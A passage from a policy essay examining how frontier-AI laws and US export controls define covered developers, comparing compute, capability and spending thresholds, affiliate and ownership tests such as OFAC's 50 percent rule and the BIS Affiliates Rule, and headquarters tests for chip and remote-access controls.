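Ball and Ramakrishnan expect such methods to work even better for AI, because so few companies can claim to be at the frontier that a bad-faith attempt to evade the law would be obvious.

Even if everyone knows that three laboratories belong to the same group, the regulator needs a legal basis for adding their budgets together. Courts mostly use veil piercing and substantive consolidation after something has gone wrong, and the outcome depends on the facts of each case, but a developer needs to know in advance whether it has to publish a report. The focus on bad faith is also a problem, because the rule for adding up a group's spending shouldn't depend on motive. A group that set up its subsidiaries years ago for tax or licensing reasons has evaded nothing, but its total spending is still $1.2 billion. Of the four methods, a common control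 test is the closest to what a statute would need, because legislators can write it into the definition from the start.

In one sense, a company is clearly easier to rearrange than a training run. Registering a subsidiary costs little, while training with less compute usually produces a weaker model, although Arnold and Bernardo accept that distillation (training a small model on a larger one's outputs) is a serious complication.

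Whether a corporate group can avoid a threshold by dividing its work among subsidiaries depends on what the law counts. If the law counts each company's compute separately, the group can divide a training run as easily as a budget. New subsidiaries make no difference if it counts all the compute that went into the finished model. Similarly, a spending threshold that includes affiliates removes most of the benefit of dividing a budget. How often firms split themselves for this purpose is an empirical question.

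### A definition based on capability

A third position is that legislators should define frontier AI by capabilities relevant to the risks in question, rather than by training compute or company size. Maldonado argues for this in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, published by the Center for Data Innovation. She notes that when the Biden administration chose 10^26 operations in 2023, no model on the market had crossed that threshold, and that the first to do so was xAI's Grok 3 in February 2025. A threshold meant for a handful of models may soon cover hundreds, while smaller models made by distillation or similar techniques can have much of a large model's ability at a fraction of the cost. New York's original law covered distilled models, but the March 2026 amendments removed them.

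Maldonado wants Congress to have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation write the definition, in consultation with industry, and update it regularly. She cites as precedent the EU AI Act, which defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. The act also lets a developer whose model was trained with more than 10^25 operations argue that it is less capable than the most advanced models, and lets the Commission amend the thresholds as algorithms and chips improve.

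A threshold based on a model's capabilities would fit the purpose of a law on catastrophic risk better than one based on compute or spending. It would also handle a divided training run, because the model that sister companies A and B trained together has the same capabilities as it would if a single company had trained it.

Those capabilities are hard to determine. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that if discovering a dangerous property triggers regulation, developers have a reason not to look for it. Experts also disagree about which properties are dangerous and how to measure them, and some risks may appear during training, before there is a finished model to test. A regulator could run the tests itself, but it would probably still need a rough filter such as compute to decide which models to test. *Frontier AI Auditing* points out that imperfect substitutes for capability are often easier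 to administer, and that companies can more easily predict whether they will be covered.

### Somebody has to answer for the model

A model-based threshold does not need a definition of a company, because an official can count the operations used to train a model, or test what it can do, without knowing who owns the developer. But only a legal person can publish a report or pay a fine, so the law still has to name one once a model is above the threshold.

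Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that uploads its model to another company's website for others to download remains the provider, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* explains. The provider is harder to identify in joint projects, because it may be the coordinator or, as Freshfields notes, the consortium itself. A consortium that exists only as a contract among companies may have no legal personality, which would make it difficult to fine. These details have mattered more since August 2, 2026, when the Commission gained the power to enforce the duties on general-purpose models, including with fines.

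Company boundaries affect what counts as a separate model. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains that the one-third rule for modifications applies only to downstream companies, never to the original provider. For example, a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations might receive another 1.2 × 10^25, which is 40 percent of the original amount. If the original provider does the extra training, the result is still the same model. If an unrelated company does it, that company becomes the provider of a new model, with duties limited to the modification. If a sister company does it, the outcome depends on whether it is acting on the provider's behalf.

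So under a model-based law the problem arises only in assigning the duty, while under an entity-based law it also arises in applying the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan seem aware of this, since their conclusion refers to "related entities acting in concert", but their sample trigger omits those words. The scope provisions in Anthropic's framework don't mention affiliates either, so a group could try to divide its AI revenue and research spending between companies in the same way.

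The simplest fix is to borrow SB 53's wording and count a developer's spending "together with its affiliates". Together, the three subsidiaries would then exceed the threshold, with $1.2 billion in spending. Because the group is not a legal person, the law would still have to specify whether the duties fall on all three subsidiaries, on the parent, or on whichever company trains a particular model.

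For catastrophic risk, the most sensible unit is the model for compute and capability, and the group for money. The duties should fall on a named company with enough authority over the work to carry them out. But a group's total depends on which companies belong to it. If outside investors hold 60 percent of the votes in one of the three subsidiaries, the group's spending is $1.2 billion when the parent still controls that subsidiary and $800 million when it doesn't.

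## Ownership and control as the test of an affiliate

Suppose the parent in that example keeps the other 40 percent of the votes in its third subsidiary. Under a percentage test, where the threshold is usually 50 percent, the subsidiary drops out of the group. Under a test of control in fact, the authority looks for whoever actually directs the company, so the subsidiary could be in or out of the group. SB 53 defines an affiliate by control and names no percentage, so a California court would probably have to consider the facts.

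A percentage test still needs a rule about what to count. A founder might hold 20 percent of a company's shares with ten votes each, while one investor holds the other 80 percent with one vote each. The founder then has 200 of every 280 votes, or 71 percent. The company belongs to the investor's group if the law counts shares, but to the founder's if it counts votes.

No formula determines control in fact, but voting is a natural place to start. If a single fund holds the outside 60 percent of the third subsidiary, it can always outvote the parent. If thousands of small shareholders hold that 60 percent and vote only half of those shares, the parent casts 40 of every 70 votes, or 57 percent, and will normally win. The authority can then look at who appoints the directors, who can veto the budget, and whether the company depends on a contract that one firm could end.

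Outsiders can check an ownership percentage more easily than control in fact. Legislators usually care about who could make the subsidiary comply, and a control-in-fact test is closer to that concern. Under that test, though, a company may not know its status until a regulator or court decides.

### The Treasury's 50 percent rule

US sanctions law has the most detailed percentage test. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) lists people and companies whose property Americans must freeze, and calls them blocked persons. Under OFAC's *Revised Guidance on Entities Owned by Persons* (2014), a company is blocked if blocked persons own 50 percent or more of it, directly or indirectly, even if it is not on the list.

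OFAC counts a stake held through an intermediate company only when blocked persons own at least half of that company, in which case the company's entire stake counts. Otherwise, OFAC disregards the stake instead of attributing a proportional part of it to the blocked owner, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *OFAC Issues New Guidance on Entities Owned by Blocked Persons*.

To apply the rule, an exporter or bank starts with the blocked persons and finds every company in which their stakes add up to at least 50 percent. It then treats those companies as blocked persons too, and repeats the search until it finds no new companies.

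The result can differ greatly from a person's economic share, which is the portion of a company's profits that would eventually reach that person. In these three chains, X is a blocked person, and A and B are companies that are not on any list.

| Who owns what | Stake in B that counts | X's economic share of B | Does B count as blocked? |
|---|---|---|---|
| X owns 50% of A; A owns 50% of B | 50% | 25% | Yes |
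| X owns 49% of A; A owns 100% of B | 0% | 49% | No |
| X owns 50% of A and 10% of B; A owns 40% of B | 40% + 10% = 50% | 20% + 10% = 30% | Yes |

The chain with two 50 percent stakes is OFAC's own example. If B owned half of another company, that company would also count as blocked, although X's economic share of it would be only 12.5 percent. In the chain with the 10 percent direct stake, if X sold one percentage point of A, A's 40 percent stake in B would stop counting. The counted stake in B would then fall from 50 percent to 10 percent, while X's economic share would fall only from 30 percent to 29.6 percent.

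This makes sense if the aim is to track control rather than profits. Whoever decides how A votes controls all of A's votes in B, not half of them. A stake of exactly 50 percent is awkward because its holder can block a decision but can't force one through. The rule covers an evenly split joint venture even when the other partner has done nothing wrong and has an equal veto.

OFAC also adds together the stakes of different blocked persons. If one owns 30 percent of a company and another owns 20 percent, the company counts as blocked, even if the two owners have no connection to each other. According to the law firm White & Case, OFAC informally advised until August 2014 that such a company would not be blocked.

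Adding separate owners' stakes together suits sanctions, because a payment that benefits any sanctioned owner defeats their purpose. It would be odd in a revenue threshold for AI developers. If two unrelated technology companies own 30 and 20 percent of a laboratory and its employees own the rest, neither company can control the laboratory. Unless the two have agreed to vote together, there is little reason to add their revenue to the laboratory's.

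The general rule also leaves out a company that a blocked person controls with 45 percent of the shares. OFAC still advises caution with companies that a blocked person may control by other means, because it may later add them to its sanctions list. A few sanctions programs, such as the one on Cuba, cover control as well as ownership.

### The Commerce Department's Affiliates Rule

In September 2025 the US Commerce Department extended the same arithmetic to exports. Its Bureau of Industry and Security keeps the Entity List, which names foreign companies and organizations that need a license to receive American goods and technology, including AI chips. (Other chip rules depend on where a buyer's ultimate parent has its headquarters.)

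Until then, a listing applied to the named company but not to its subsidiaries, because each subsidiary is a separate legal person. It also did not apply to all of the company's own branches. When the Bureau published the new rule in the Federal Register (2025), it explained that the Malaysian sales office of a listed Chinese company fell outside the listing unless the Bureau had also listed the office or the goods were meant for the Chinese company. The Bureau worried that listed companies could form new companies, and it was repeatedly issuing rules to add affiliates by name.

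Under the Affiliates Rule, which took effect on September 29, 2025, the restrictions also apply to any foreign company in which one or more listed companies own a combined 50 percent or more. The rule covers foreign branches too. The Bureau chose 50 percent largely because exporters were already using that figure to comply with the Treasury's rule. It invited comments on whether the figure should be lower.

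Stakes add up as they do under the Treasury's rule, so a company owned 30 percent by one listed company and 20 percent by another falls within the restrictions, as National Law Review notes. If the two owners face different restrictions, the company they own inherits the stricter ones. In the Bureau's example, Company A needs a license for every item under US export jurisdiction, and officials presume they will refuse it. Company B needs a license only for items on a narrower control list, and officials decide case by case. A owns 35 percent of Company C and B owns 15 percent. C gets A's terms, and would still get them if the two stakes were reversed.

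The strictest terms also pass down the chain of ownership. C owns half of Company D, so D inherits A's terms. If A held only 15 percent of C, A's economic share of D would be 7.5 percent, yet officials would still presume refusal for any export to D. The rule is this strict because the Bureau is trying to prevent C or D from passing goods on to A, which even a small owner might be able to arrange.

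An exporter often can't find out who owns a private company in another country. Under Red Flag 29, a warning to exporters in the rule, an exporter that knows a listed company owns part of a customer, but not how much, must find out the percentage, obtain a license or identify an exception that applies. Winston & Strawn's *The BIS 50 Percent Ownership Rule* (2025) describes the available exceptions as extremely narrow and often nonexistent. Liability is strict, so an exporter that ships to a covered company without a license has broken the rule even if it didn't know who the owners were, though what it knew can affect the penalty.

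Some of this remained unclear to exporters. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Adds New FAQs to Clarify Affiliates Rule* includes questions about how much research the Bureau expects when nothing about a customer looks suspicious, and how officials would decide on a license application if they couldn't work out the ownership percentages themselves.

A similar presumption would be fairer in an AI threshold law, because a laboratory can usually find out who owns its own shares, while an exporter has to investigate a stranger. A legislature could reasonably treat a laboratory as part of a suspected parent's group until it produced its share register.

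### Why control was not enough

The Affiliates Rule would not automatically cover a customer even if a listed company owned 49 percent of it and appointed its whole board. ArentFox Schiff reports that the Commerce Department confirmed this in its published answers to exporters' questions. An overlapping board or a large minority stake is only a warning sign that calls for more research.

The Bureau said it made this choice mainly because matching the Treasury's test was convenient. Strict liability is probably another good reason. Share registers are already hard to obtain, but people outside the company may have no way to learn of a private agreement about who appoints directors, and it would be harsh to punish an exporter for failing to discover one.

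The rules address control in two other ways. The committee that runs the Entity List can add a company by name, even if listed companies own less than 50 percent of it, when specific facts point to a significant risk. The committee can add a company by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove one. An exporter also may not deal with any company, affiliated or not, that it has reason to know is acting as a front for a listed one.

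The committee can also exempt a company above 50 percent that poses little risk of passing goods to its owner. The automatic rule doesn't apply to American companies, so a listed Chinese company's wholly owned subsidiary in California falls outside it, though other export controls may still apply.

### Six weeks in force

The rule was in effect for only six weeks. Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in South Korea at the end of October 2025, and the United States agreed to suspend the rule in exchange for China suspending its export restrictions on rare earth minerals, according to Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *US Formally Delays Affiliates Rule for One Year in US-China Pact* (2025) calls suspending the rule one of the administration's key concessions.

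In a Federal Register notice (2025), the Bureau suspended all of the rule's changes, including the duty to resolve unknown ownership, from November 10, 2025 until November 9, 2026. The two governments later extended their trade truce by two months. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) continues the suspension until January 10, 2027, the day the extended truce ends. After that date the rule returns unless the Bureau acts again. According to National Law Review, the rule is likely to remain a bargaining tool, which makes its future hard to predict.

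While the suspension lasts, the older standard applies, and a listed company's separate subsidiary is generally not subject to the parent's restrictions. The Treasury's rule still applies to blocked persons.

There is therefore little evidence of how the rule works in practice. A temporary license also exempted some sales to allied countries and joint ventures for the whole six weeks. Winston & Strawn believed that the rule covered "many thousands" of additional companies, but the Bureau estimated that suspending it for a year would reduce license applications by only 245. Both figures could be right if most of those companies buy little from the United States, or if exporters would rather stop selling to them than apply for a license.

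### A percentage test in a private contract

In early September 2025, a few weeks before the Affiliates Rule appeared, Anthropic announced a similar restriction. It already refused to sell to customers in certain regions, including China. It now also refused companies more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by firms headquartered in those regions, wherever the companies operated. Anthropic said it was concerned about control from those regions, and it used majority ownership as the test.

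An evenly split joint venture meets a threshold of "50 percent or more" but not one of "more than 50 percent". If a Chinese company and a Singaporean company each own half of a customer, the customer does not meet Anthropic's threshold. A rule like the Treasury's would cover it if the Chinese company were on the list.

Sellers also need a method for calculating indirect stakes. Suppose a Chinese firm owns 60 percent of a Singaporean holding company, which owns 60 percent of the customer. Multiplying the stakes gives the Chinese firm 36 percent of the customer, while the Treasury's method gives it 60 percent. A seller that doesn't choose one method will treat similar customers differently.

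Anthropic can tolerate more uncertainty than a regulator can. A company may turn away a customer because its ownership looks doubtful, and if the company is wrong, it usually loses a sale. A regulator that wrongly counts a laboratory as someone's affiliate has to defend the decision in court.

### The EU's partner and linked enterprises

All these rules treat a company either as fully part of a group or as not part of it at all. The European Commission's Recommendation 2003/361/EC on small and medium-sized enterprises has an intermediate category. A business qualifies as small or medium-sized if it has fewer than 250 staff and either annual turnover of up to €50 million or a balance sheet total of up to €43 million. Before comparing a business with those limits, an official adds figures from related businesses.

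Under the EU test, two businesses are partners if one holds at least 25 percent of the other's capital or votes, whichever percentage is higher, and they are not linked. The official then adds the partner's figures in proportion to the stake. Businesses are linked if one holds a majority of the other's votes, can appoint or remove most of its board, or has a dominant influence over it by contract. In that case the official adds all of the linked business's figures.

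If an investor with 1,000 staff owns 20 percent of a laboratory with 100, the test counts only the laboratory's own staff. At 30 percent, it also counts 300 of the investor's staff, and the total of 400 is too high for the laboratory to qualify as medium-sized. If the investor holds 60 percent of the votes, all 1,000 of its staff count.

As adopted in 2024, Article 63 of the EU AI Act let businesses with fewer than ten staff use a simplified quality management system for high-risk AI, but only if they had no partner or linked enterprises. So a tiny firm with a large industrial shareholder could not use it.

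The proportional method reduces the sudden jump at 50 percent, but it would work badly with a revenue threshold as low as SB 53's. An investor with $2 billion in revenue and a 25 percent stake would add $500 million to a laboratory's total, which would put a laboratory with any revenue of its own over the threshold. Most large technology companies earn many times $2 billion, so a laboratory that sold one of them a quarter of its shares would be a large developer. The recommendation exempts venture capital firms, universities and some institutional investors from the partner rule, provided they don't control the business, but a technology company investing its own money would not normally qualify.

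Adding part of a partner's size to a business's own is reasonable when deciding whether the business needs public support, because a business with a rich shareholder can probably raise money more easily. It makes less sense when deciding whether the business can pay compliance costs, because a shareholder with 25 percent has no general duty to contribute.

### Large investors in AI laboratories

Cloud and chip companies have invested billions of dollars in AI laboratories while holding well under half their shares. Vaithyanathan (2026), in *Why Merger Law Misses Frontier AI's Ownership Structure*, counts eight transactions between leading laboratories and large technology companies that competition authorities in four jurisdictions have reviewed since late 2023. The authorities decided nearly all of these transactions fell outside merger law.

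The UK's review of Microsoft and OpenAI shows how an authority assesses de facto control. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) found that Microsoft had a high degree of material influence over OpenAI's commercial policy. Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, had informal access to its governance, had been its only supplier of computing power and held an exclusive license to its intellectual property. But the CMA concluded that this influence did not amount to de facto control, because OpenAI had become less dependent on Microsoft. OpenAI had found new investors and a bank credit facility, and it had renegotiated the computing contract to give Microsoft a right of first refusal instead of exclusivity.

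The CMA acknowledged that there is no "bright line" between material influence and de facto control. The facts later changed in October 2025, when OpenAI reorganized and Microsoft disclosed a stake of about 27 percent and gave up its right of first refusal.

Whether Microsoft is OpenAI's affiliate hardly matters under SB 53, because OpenAI's own revenue is far above the $500 million threshold. Affiliate status would matter a great deal for a young laboratory with $20 million in revenue that trained a model above 10^26 operations on chips from a cloud company with a 27 percent stake in the laboratory. A 50 percent test would count only the laboratory's $20 million, while the EU's method would add 27 percent of the cloud company's revenue, which would almost certainly put the laboratory over the threshold.

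Under a test of control in fact, the outcome would depend on evidence like the CMA's. The laboratory might change its status by opening a credit line and signing a contract with a second cloud supplier, without anyone selling a share. This wouldn't necessarily be avoidance, because a laboratory with several suppliers is more independent. A law with a look-back period would have to specify whether control counts on the last day of the year, on the day the laboratory starts training, or at any time in between.

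Meta's stake in Scale AI, a company that prepares training data for AI developers, is just below the usual ownership threshold. In June 2025 Meta bought 49 percent of Scale for about $14 billion, reportedly without votes, and Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, moved to Meta to lead its AI work. Under the Treasury's method, a 49 percent stake is not counted when calculating ownership further down the chain. Under the EU's method, 49 percent of Meta's figures would be added to Scale's, because the recommendation uses the share of capital when it is higher than the share of votes. The lack of votes is evidence against control in fact, but the chief executive's move suggests a closer relationship than an ordinary investment.

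None of this proves that Meta chose 49 percent to stay below a legal threshold, but Vaithyanathan reports that advisory firms increasingly describe a deal's structure as a main tool for managing the risk of merger review.

Lowering the percentage would not solve the problem. A 25 percent threshold would cover Microsoft's stake in OpenAI, but it would also cover many investors who do little more than attend meetings, and companies could avoid it by buying 24 percent. Vaithyanathan, who favors a broader approach to accumulated influence, admits that a standard broad enough to identify such influence would also include ordinary investment.

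Majority ownership can be misleading too. An investor with 60 percent of the shares but no votes may be unable to appoint any directors, yet a test that counts shares makes the laboratory its affiliate. A test based on control in fact avoids that error but can lead to others. A bank that may veto new borrowing, or a chip supplier that the laboratory can't replace, has considerable power over it, but adding the bank's revenue to the laboratory's would be absurd. An authority has to distinguish the power to refuse something from the power to run the business, and the CMA's experience suggests that this takes judgment.

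### Deals that move staff without shares

In March 2024 Microsoft hired the founders and most of the staff of Inflection, an AI laboratory, and licensed its models without buying the company. Microsoft already held a minority stake from a 2023 funding round it had helped lead, but a minority stake does not make a company an affiliate under a 50 percent ownership test. A license alone would not normally let Microsoft direct the remaining business either.

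Merger authorities gave less weight to the lack of shares. Vaithyanathan reports that the CMA cleared the Inflection deal on its merits but found that Microsoft's deals with OpenAI and Mistral were not reviewable mergers. Brazil ordered a merger review because it thought the arrangement was in substance an ordinary acquisition. It used a discretionary power to examine deals below the revenue thresholds for mandatory notification.

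A merger authority can look at what moved from one company to another, but a definition of affiliate describes a continuing relationship between two companies. After a deal that moves engineers to the buyer, there may be no such relationship. Anything the engineers train there is the buyer's work, and the buyer's revenue counts as usual.

The more likely gap concerns compute used before the deal. Suppose a laboratory trains a model with 7 × 10^25 operations, and a technology company then hires its engineers, licenses the model and continues training it with another 5 × 10^25. As with the sister companies A and B, the finished model is above 10^26 operations although neither company used that much. A rule that adds the compute of affiliates doesn't help because the two companies aren't affiliates, but counting all the compute used to train the finished model still works.

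A revenue threshold needs a rule about affiliates, however the law treats compute. The arrangement behind the Affiliates Rule is a good model. Affiliation is automatic at 50 percent ownership, and officials can add a company below that figure or exempt one above it for reasons specific to the company. A laboratory with scattered small investors could then work out its status from its share register, and one with a powerful minority investor would know that the regulator might designate it. AI legislators would do better to count votes than shares, and to combine investors' stakes only when the investors act together.

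Officials can designate only the relationships they know about. New York requires ownership disclosures only from developers already above the revenue threshold, and a list of shareholders doesn't show an exclusive computing contract. To inform these designations, the disclosure duty would have to apply to every frontier developer and cover major suppliers and licenses as well as owners.

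## Headquarters and ultimate parent as the test

The Treasury's rule and the Affiliates Rule both start with named companies and work down to the companies they own. American chip rules also work in the opposite direction, with the exporter following a customer's chain of ownership up to the ultimate parent and finding out which country that parent has its headquarters in. The parent doesn't have to be on a list, so the test covers even newly registered companies. But the outcome depends on what counts as a headquarters, and a company can often move its managers more easily than it can replace its owners.

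### Four places where a company can be

The place of incorporation is the country or state under whose law the founders formed the company. They choose it, and the company need not do any business there. The registered office is the address where officials and opponents in lawsuits can deliver documents, and it often belongs to an agent that serves thousands of companies. The principal place of business is a legal term for where a company mainly operates, which could mean where most of the work happens or where the managers work. Headquarters is a more everyday term for the office from which senior managers run the company.

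A company can be incorporated in one country and run from another. Alibaba's parent company is incorporated in the Cayman Islands, but its managers run the group from Hangzhou. Many Chinese technology groups have a similar structure, because a Cayman parent made it easier to raise money from foreign investors. A chip rule based on incorporation would be simple to apply, since anyone can look up in a register where a company is incorporated, but it would miss most of the companies it was meant to cover.

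### Hertz and the bare office

The best-known American decision on where a company is located, *Hertz Corp. v. Friend* (2010), concerned the jurisdiction of federal courts. A federal statute treats a corporation as a citizen of the state that incorporated it and of the state where it has its principal place of business. The US Supreme Court had to decide what "principal place of business" meant. Two Californian employees had sued the car rental company Hertz over wages in a California court. Hertz wanted to move the case to a federal court, which it could do only if it was not a citizen of California.

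Hertz had its head office in Park Ridge, New Jersey. California had 273 of its 1,606 rental locations and about 2,300 of its 11,230 full-time employees, more than any other state. The lower courts compared the amount of business in each state and chose California as the principal place of business. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that method and held that a company's principal place of business is its "nerve center", where its senior officers direct, control and coordinate its activities.

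A company's nerve center is normally its headquarters, but an office that directors visit only for board meetings does not qualify. To guard against manipulation, the Court said that if a supposed nerve center is just a mail drop box, a bare office with a computer, or the site of an annual executive retreat, judges should look for the place where officers actually run the company.

The Court chose this test largely because it was simple, and accepted that it would produce some odd results. A laboratory with 900 engineers in Toronto and five executives in San Francisco would have its nerve center in San Francisco. That makes much more sense if the law's purpose depends on who gives the orders than if it depends on where the work happens.

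The test is harder to apply to a holding company, which may have almost no operations to direct. In *Johnson v. SmithKline Beecham* (2013), a federal appeals court accepted Wilmington, Delaware, as the principal place of business of a GlaxoSmithKline holding company. The company rented a small office there, and its directors held short quarterly meetings. The court thought this was enough because the company did little except own other companies.

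An ultimate parent is often a holding company. A group whose executives all work in Shenzhen could put a holding company at the top, have its directors meet in Singapore four times a year, and argue that the ultimate parent has its headquarters there. A chip regulator should therefore look at where executives run the group's business, not where the parent's directors meet. *Hertz* interprets a statute about courts, so it does not bind the Commerce Department on this point.

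### The guidance of May 2026

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has used a headquarters test for AI chips since November 17, 2023. Exporters need a license to sell advanced chips to any company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. This section calls them "covered companies." BIS calls the embargoed countries Country Group D:5, which includes China, Russia, Iran and 19 others. For these purposes, China includes Hong Kong.

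The test almost disappeared by accident. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide chip licensing system, and moved the headquarters requirement for the most powerful chips into it. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Exporters then had reason to wonder whether they still needed a license to ship chips to, for example, a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia.

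On Sunday, May 31, 2026, BIS answered that they did. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) explains that the requirement predates the AI Diffusion Rule, so the decision not to enforce that rule left the requirement in place. Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026), of the law firm Holland & Knight, call the weekend release rare. According to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*, it is unclear how many chips went to such companies in the intervening year. BIS did not tell genuine data center operators to stop using chips they already had.

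Under this test, a Malaysian subsidiary needs the same license as its parent in Shenzhen, even though it is a separate legal person and has never appeared on a list. The guidance sets no ownership percentage at which one company becomes another's parent. This hardly matters for a wholly owned subsidiary, but an evenly split joint venture between a Chinese and a Singaporean company could be hard to classify.

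### Renting the chips instead

A covered company that couldn't buy advanced chips could still rent time on them in someone else's data center. National Law Review (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top importers of AI chips after BIS tightened its controls on China, partly because data centers there supplied computing power to Chinese customers.

BIS had been cautious about treating remote access to computing as an export. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier BIS advice that a computing service falls outside the export rules because the provider ships nothing to the user. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* reports that BIS went a little further in May 2025, announcing that training models for companies headquartered in China or another embargoed country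 was a warning sign of possible use in weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence.

The rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 is much stricter. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a license to send advanced chips to a foreign data center if the exporter knows the center gives or will give covered companies access to a significant amount of computing power, defined as more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP. Knowledge includes awareness of a high probability of such access. BIS decides applications case by case.

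Total processing performance (TPP) is a chip's rated speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An Nvidia H100 performs about 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 15,832. By National Law Review's count, it takes 758 of these chips to exceed the threshold, or 334 of the newer B200s.

Aggregate TPP measures how fast a set of chips can work, whereas the thresholds in SB 53 and the EU AI Act count the operations used to train a model. At 16 bits per operation, 12,000,000 TPP is 7.5 × 10^17 operations per second. Running at full rated speed, chips with that capacity would take about 154 days to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations and a little over four years to reach SB 53's threshold of 10^26. Real training runs are slower because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. A covered company could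 therefore need a license-holding data center long before it could train a model that meets SB 53's threshold.

WilmerHale calls the threshold notably low. The AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS formally withdrew at the same time, would have allowed a customer 26,900,000 TPP a year without a license. However, that figure limited shipments, while the new threshold limits access.

The rule also applies after the chips have arrived. Suppose a data center in Thailand legally imports 2,000 H100s for local customers and later rents 1,000 of them to a company in Shanghai. BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer, so the operator needs a license even though no chip has moved. The license requirement applies to whoever has the chips, including an operator that played no part in importing them.

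Data centers that already served covered companies on a significant scale have 90 days to get a license if they want to continue. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) puts the deadline at February 17, 2027, and warns that applying by then is not enough. The rule does not expressly define "significant" for this purpose, though WilmerHale thinks BIS means the 12,000,000 threshold.

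The license requirement has two large exceptions. It does not apply to computing power that a covered company uses only for a commercial recommender system, such as one that ranks products for online shoppers, provided the arrangement is reported to BIS. This exception does not cover systems that generate new content. The requirement also does not apply to data centers inside the United States, because their chips are not exported. A Shanghai company that could rent chips in Bangkok only from a data center with a license could rent the same chips in Virginia without triggering this control.

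### Two sites with 400 chips each

Suppose a Chinese company rents 400 H100s at each of two data centers in Malaysia. Each site gives it 400 × 15,832 = 6,332,800 TPP, a little over half the threshold. The total of 12,665,600 exceeds the threshold, so the data centers' operators need to know whether to count the sites together.

Under the rule, sites count together toward the threshold if they are "linked", meaning that physical or digital networks let them share resources, balance workloads and copy data. They need not share a building or a cable. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that a group of sites can meet the threshold by operating as one pooled resource. If the two Malaysian sites are linked, renting the chips requires a license. The customer would have to give up 43 of the 800 chips to fall below the threshold.

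This definition depends on how the data centers work, not on who owns them. An operator could not escape it by putting each site in a separate subsidiary if the subsidiaries still let customers use both sites as one. The definition handles fragmentation better than most of the AI laws handle a divided training run, because nobody has to prove that the sites belong to the same corporate group.

If the sites are not linked, the customer can apparently rent 400 chips at each of them without triggering the threshold. Ten such sites would give it more than 63 million TPP in total. A single large training run would be difficult to spread across them because the chips have to exchange data constantly, but the customer could still run many separate experiments, or copies of a finished model answering users' questions, without linking the sites.

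The opposite problem arises when several customers share one site. Suppose two subsidiaries of the same Chinese group each rent 400 chips in one building, so that each is below the threshold but together they exceed it. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer finds the rule unclear on whether to add up the access of separate covered customers. The wording supports adding it up, because it refers to access for "companies" in the plural. If access were counted separately, a group could also register another subsidiary whenever it needed more chips.

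On that reading, though, two unrelated competitors could together push a data center over the threshold. The Treasury similarly adds together the stakes of unrelated blocked persons. This approach is easier to defend here than in a law about a developer's duties, because BIS is worried about how much American computing power reaches a group of countries and less about which companies there use it.

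Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) suggests that operators consider separating the computing power that serves covered companies from the rest. That could be a sensible way to keep records, but also a way to keep two sites from being linked.

### Chips "for an entity"

BIS also gave a new explanation of the 2023 control, which covers chips exported "for an entity" that has its headquarters, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters, in one of the listed places. Most exporters had taken "entity" to mean the company that received the chips. BIS now says the control always applied to chips exported on a covered company's behalf, even if they went to someone else's data center.

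There are two ways to meet that description. A covered company might pay for the chips, directly or through an intermediary, or it might be the data center's only or main remote user, which BIS defines as using more than 50 percent of the total compute. The second test has no minimum size, so it can apply to a data center far below 12,000,000 TPP.

The results differ considerably. In these four cases, the data centers use H100s and have one covered customer.

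| Chips the customer rents | TPP available to it | Share of total compute | Above the new threshold? | Main user under the older control? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 of 1,000 at one site | 6.33 million | 40% | No | No |
| 400 of 1,000 at each of two linked sites | 12.67 million | 40% | Yes | No |
| 200 of 300 at one site | 3.17 million | 67% | No | Yes |
| 1,000 of 10,000 at one site | 15.83 million | 10% | Yes | No |

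The result of the 50 percent test is easy to change without changing what the covered company gets. If the operator of the 300-chip site installs another 100 chips for local customers, the covered company still has its 200 chips, but its share falls from 67 to exactly 50 percent and it is no longer the main user.

The reinterpretation is controversial because it applies to past conduct. Companies that sold chips to data centers serving Chinese customers may have broken a rule they thought did not cover them, and BIS told violators to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about these earlier deployments contestable. According to WilmerHale, BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would have given it clearer power over cloud services. Congress had not passed the bill. A company challenging the rule in court could ask why BIS had wanted a new law if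 it already had the authority.

The new control also gives "for" a broad meaning. It can cover a customer outside the listed countries that trains a model for a covered company, helps to train one, or provides models to that company. It could therefore apply to a start-up headquartered in Singapore that rents 1,000 H100s in Malaysia to build a model for a company in Beijing. Read literally, the part about providing models could also cover a European laboratory that rents chips in Indonesia and sells ordinary access to its chatbot to a Chinese firm. BIS may not have intended that, and it is accepting comments until January 19, 2027.

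### Restructurings and spin-offs

The rule appears not to define "headquartered". It defines linked data centers, aggregate TPP and commercial recommender systems, but BIS uses "headquartered" throughout its summary and background explanation without specifying what makes an office a headquarters. An exporter has to decide whether to trust the address on the customer's website, find out where the customer's executives work, or apply something like the *Hertz* test.

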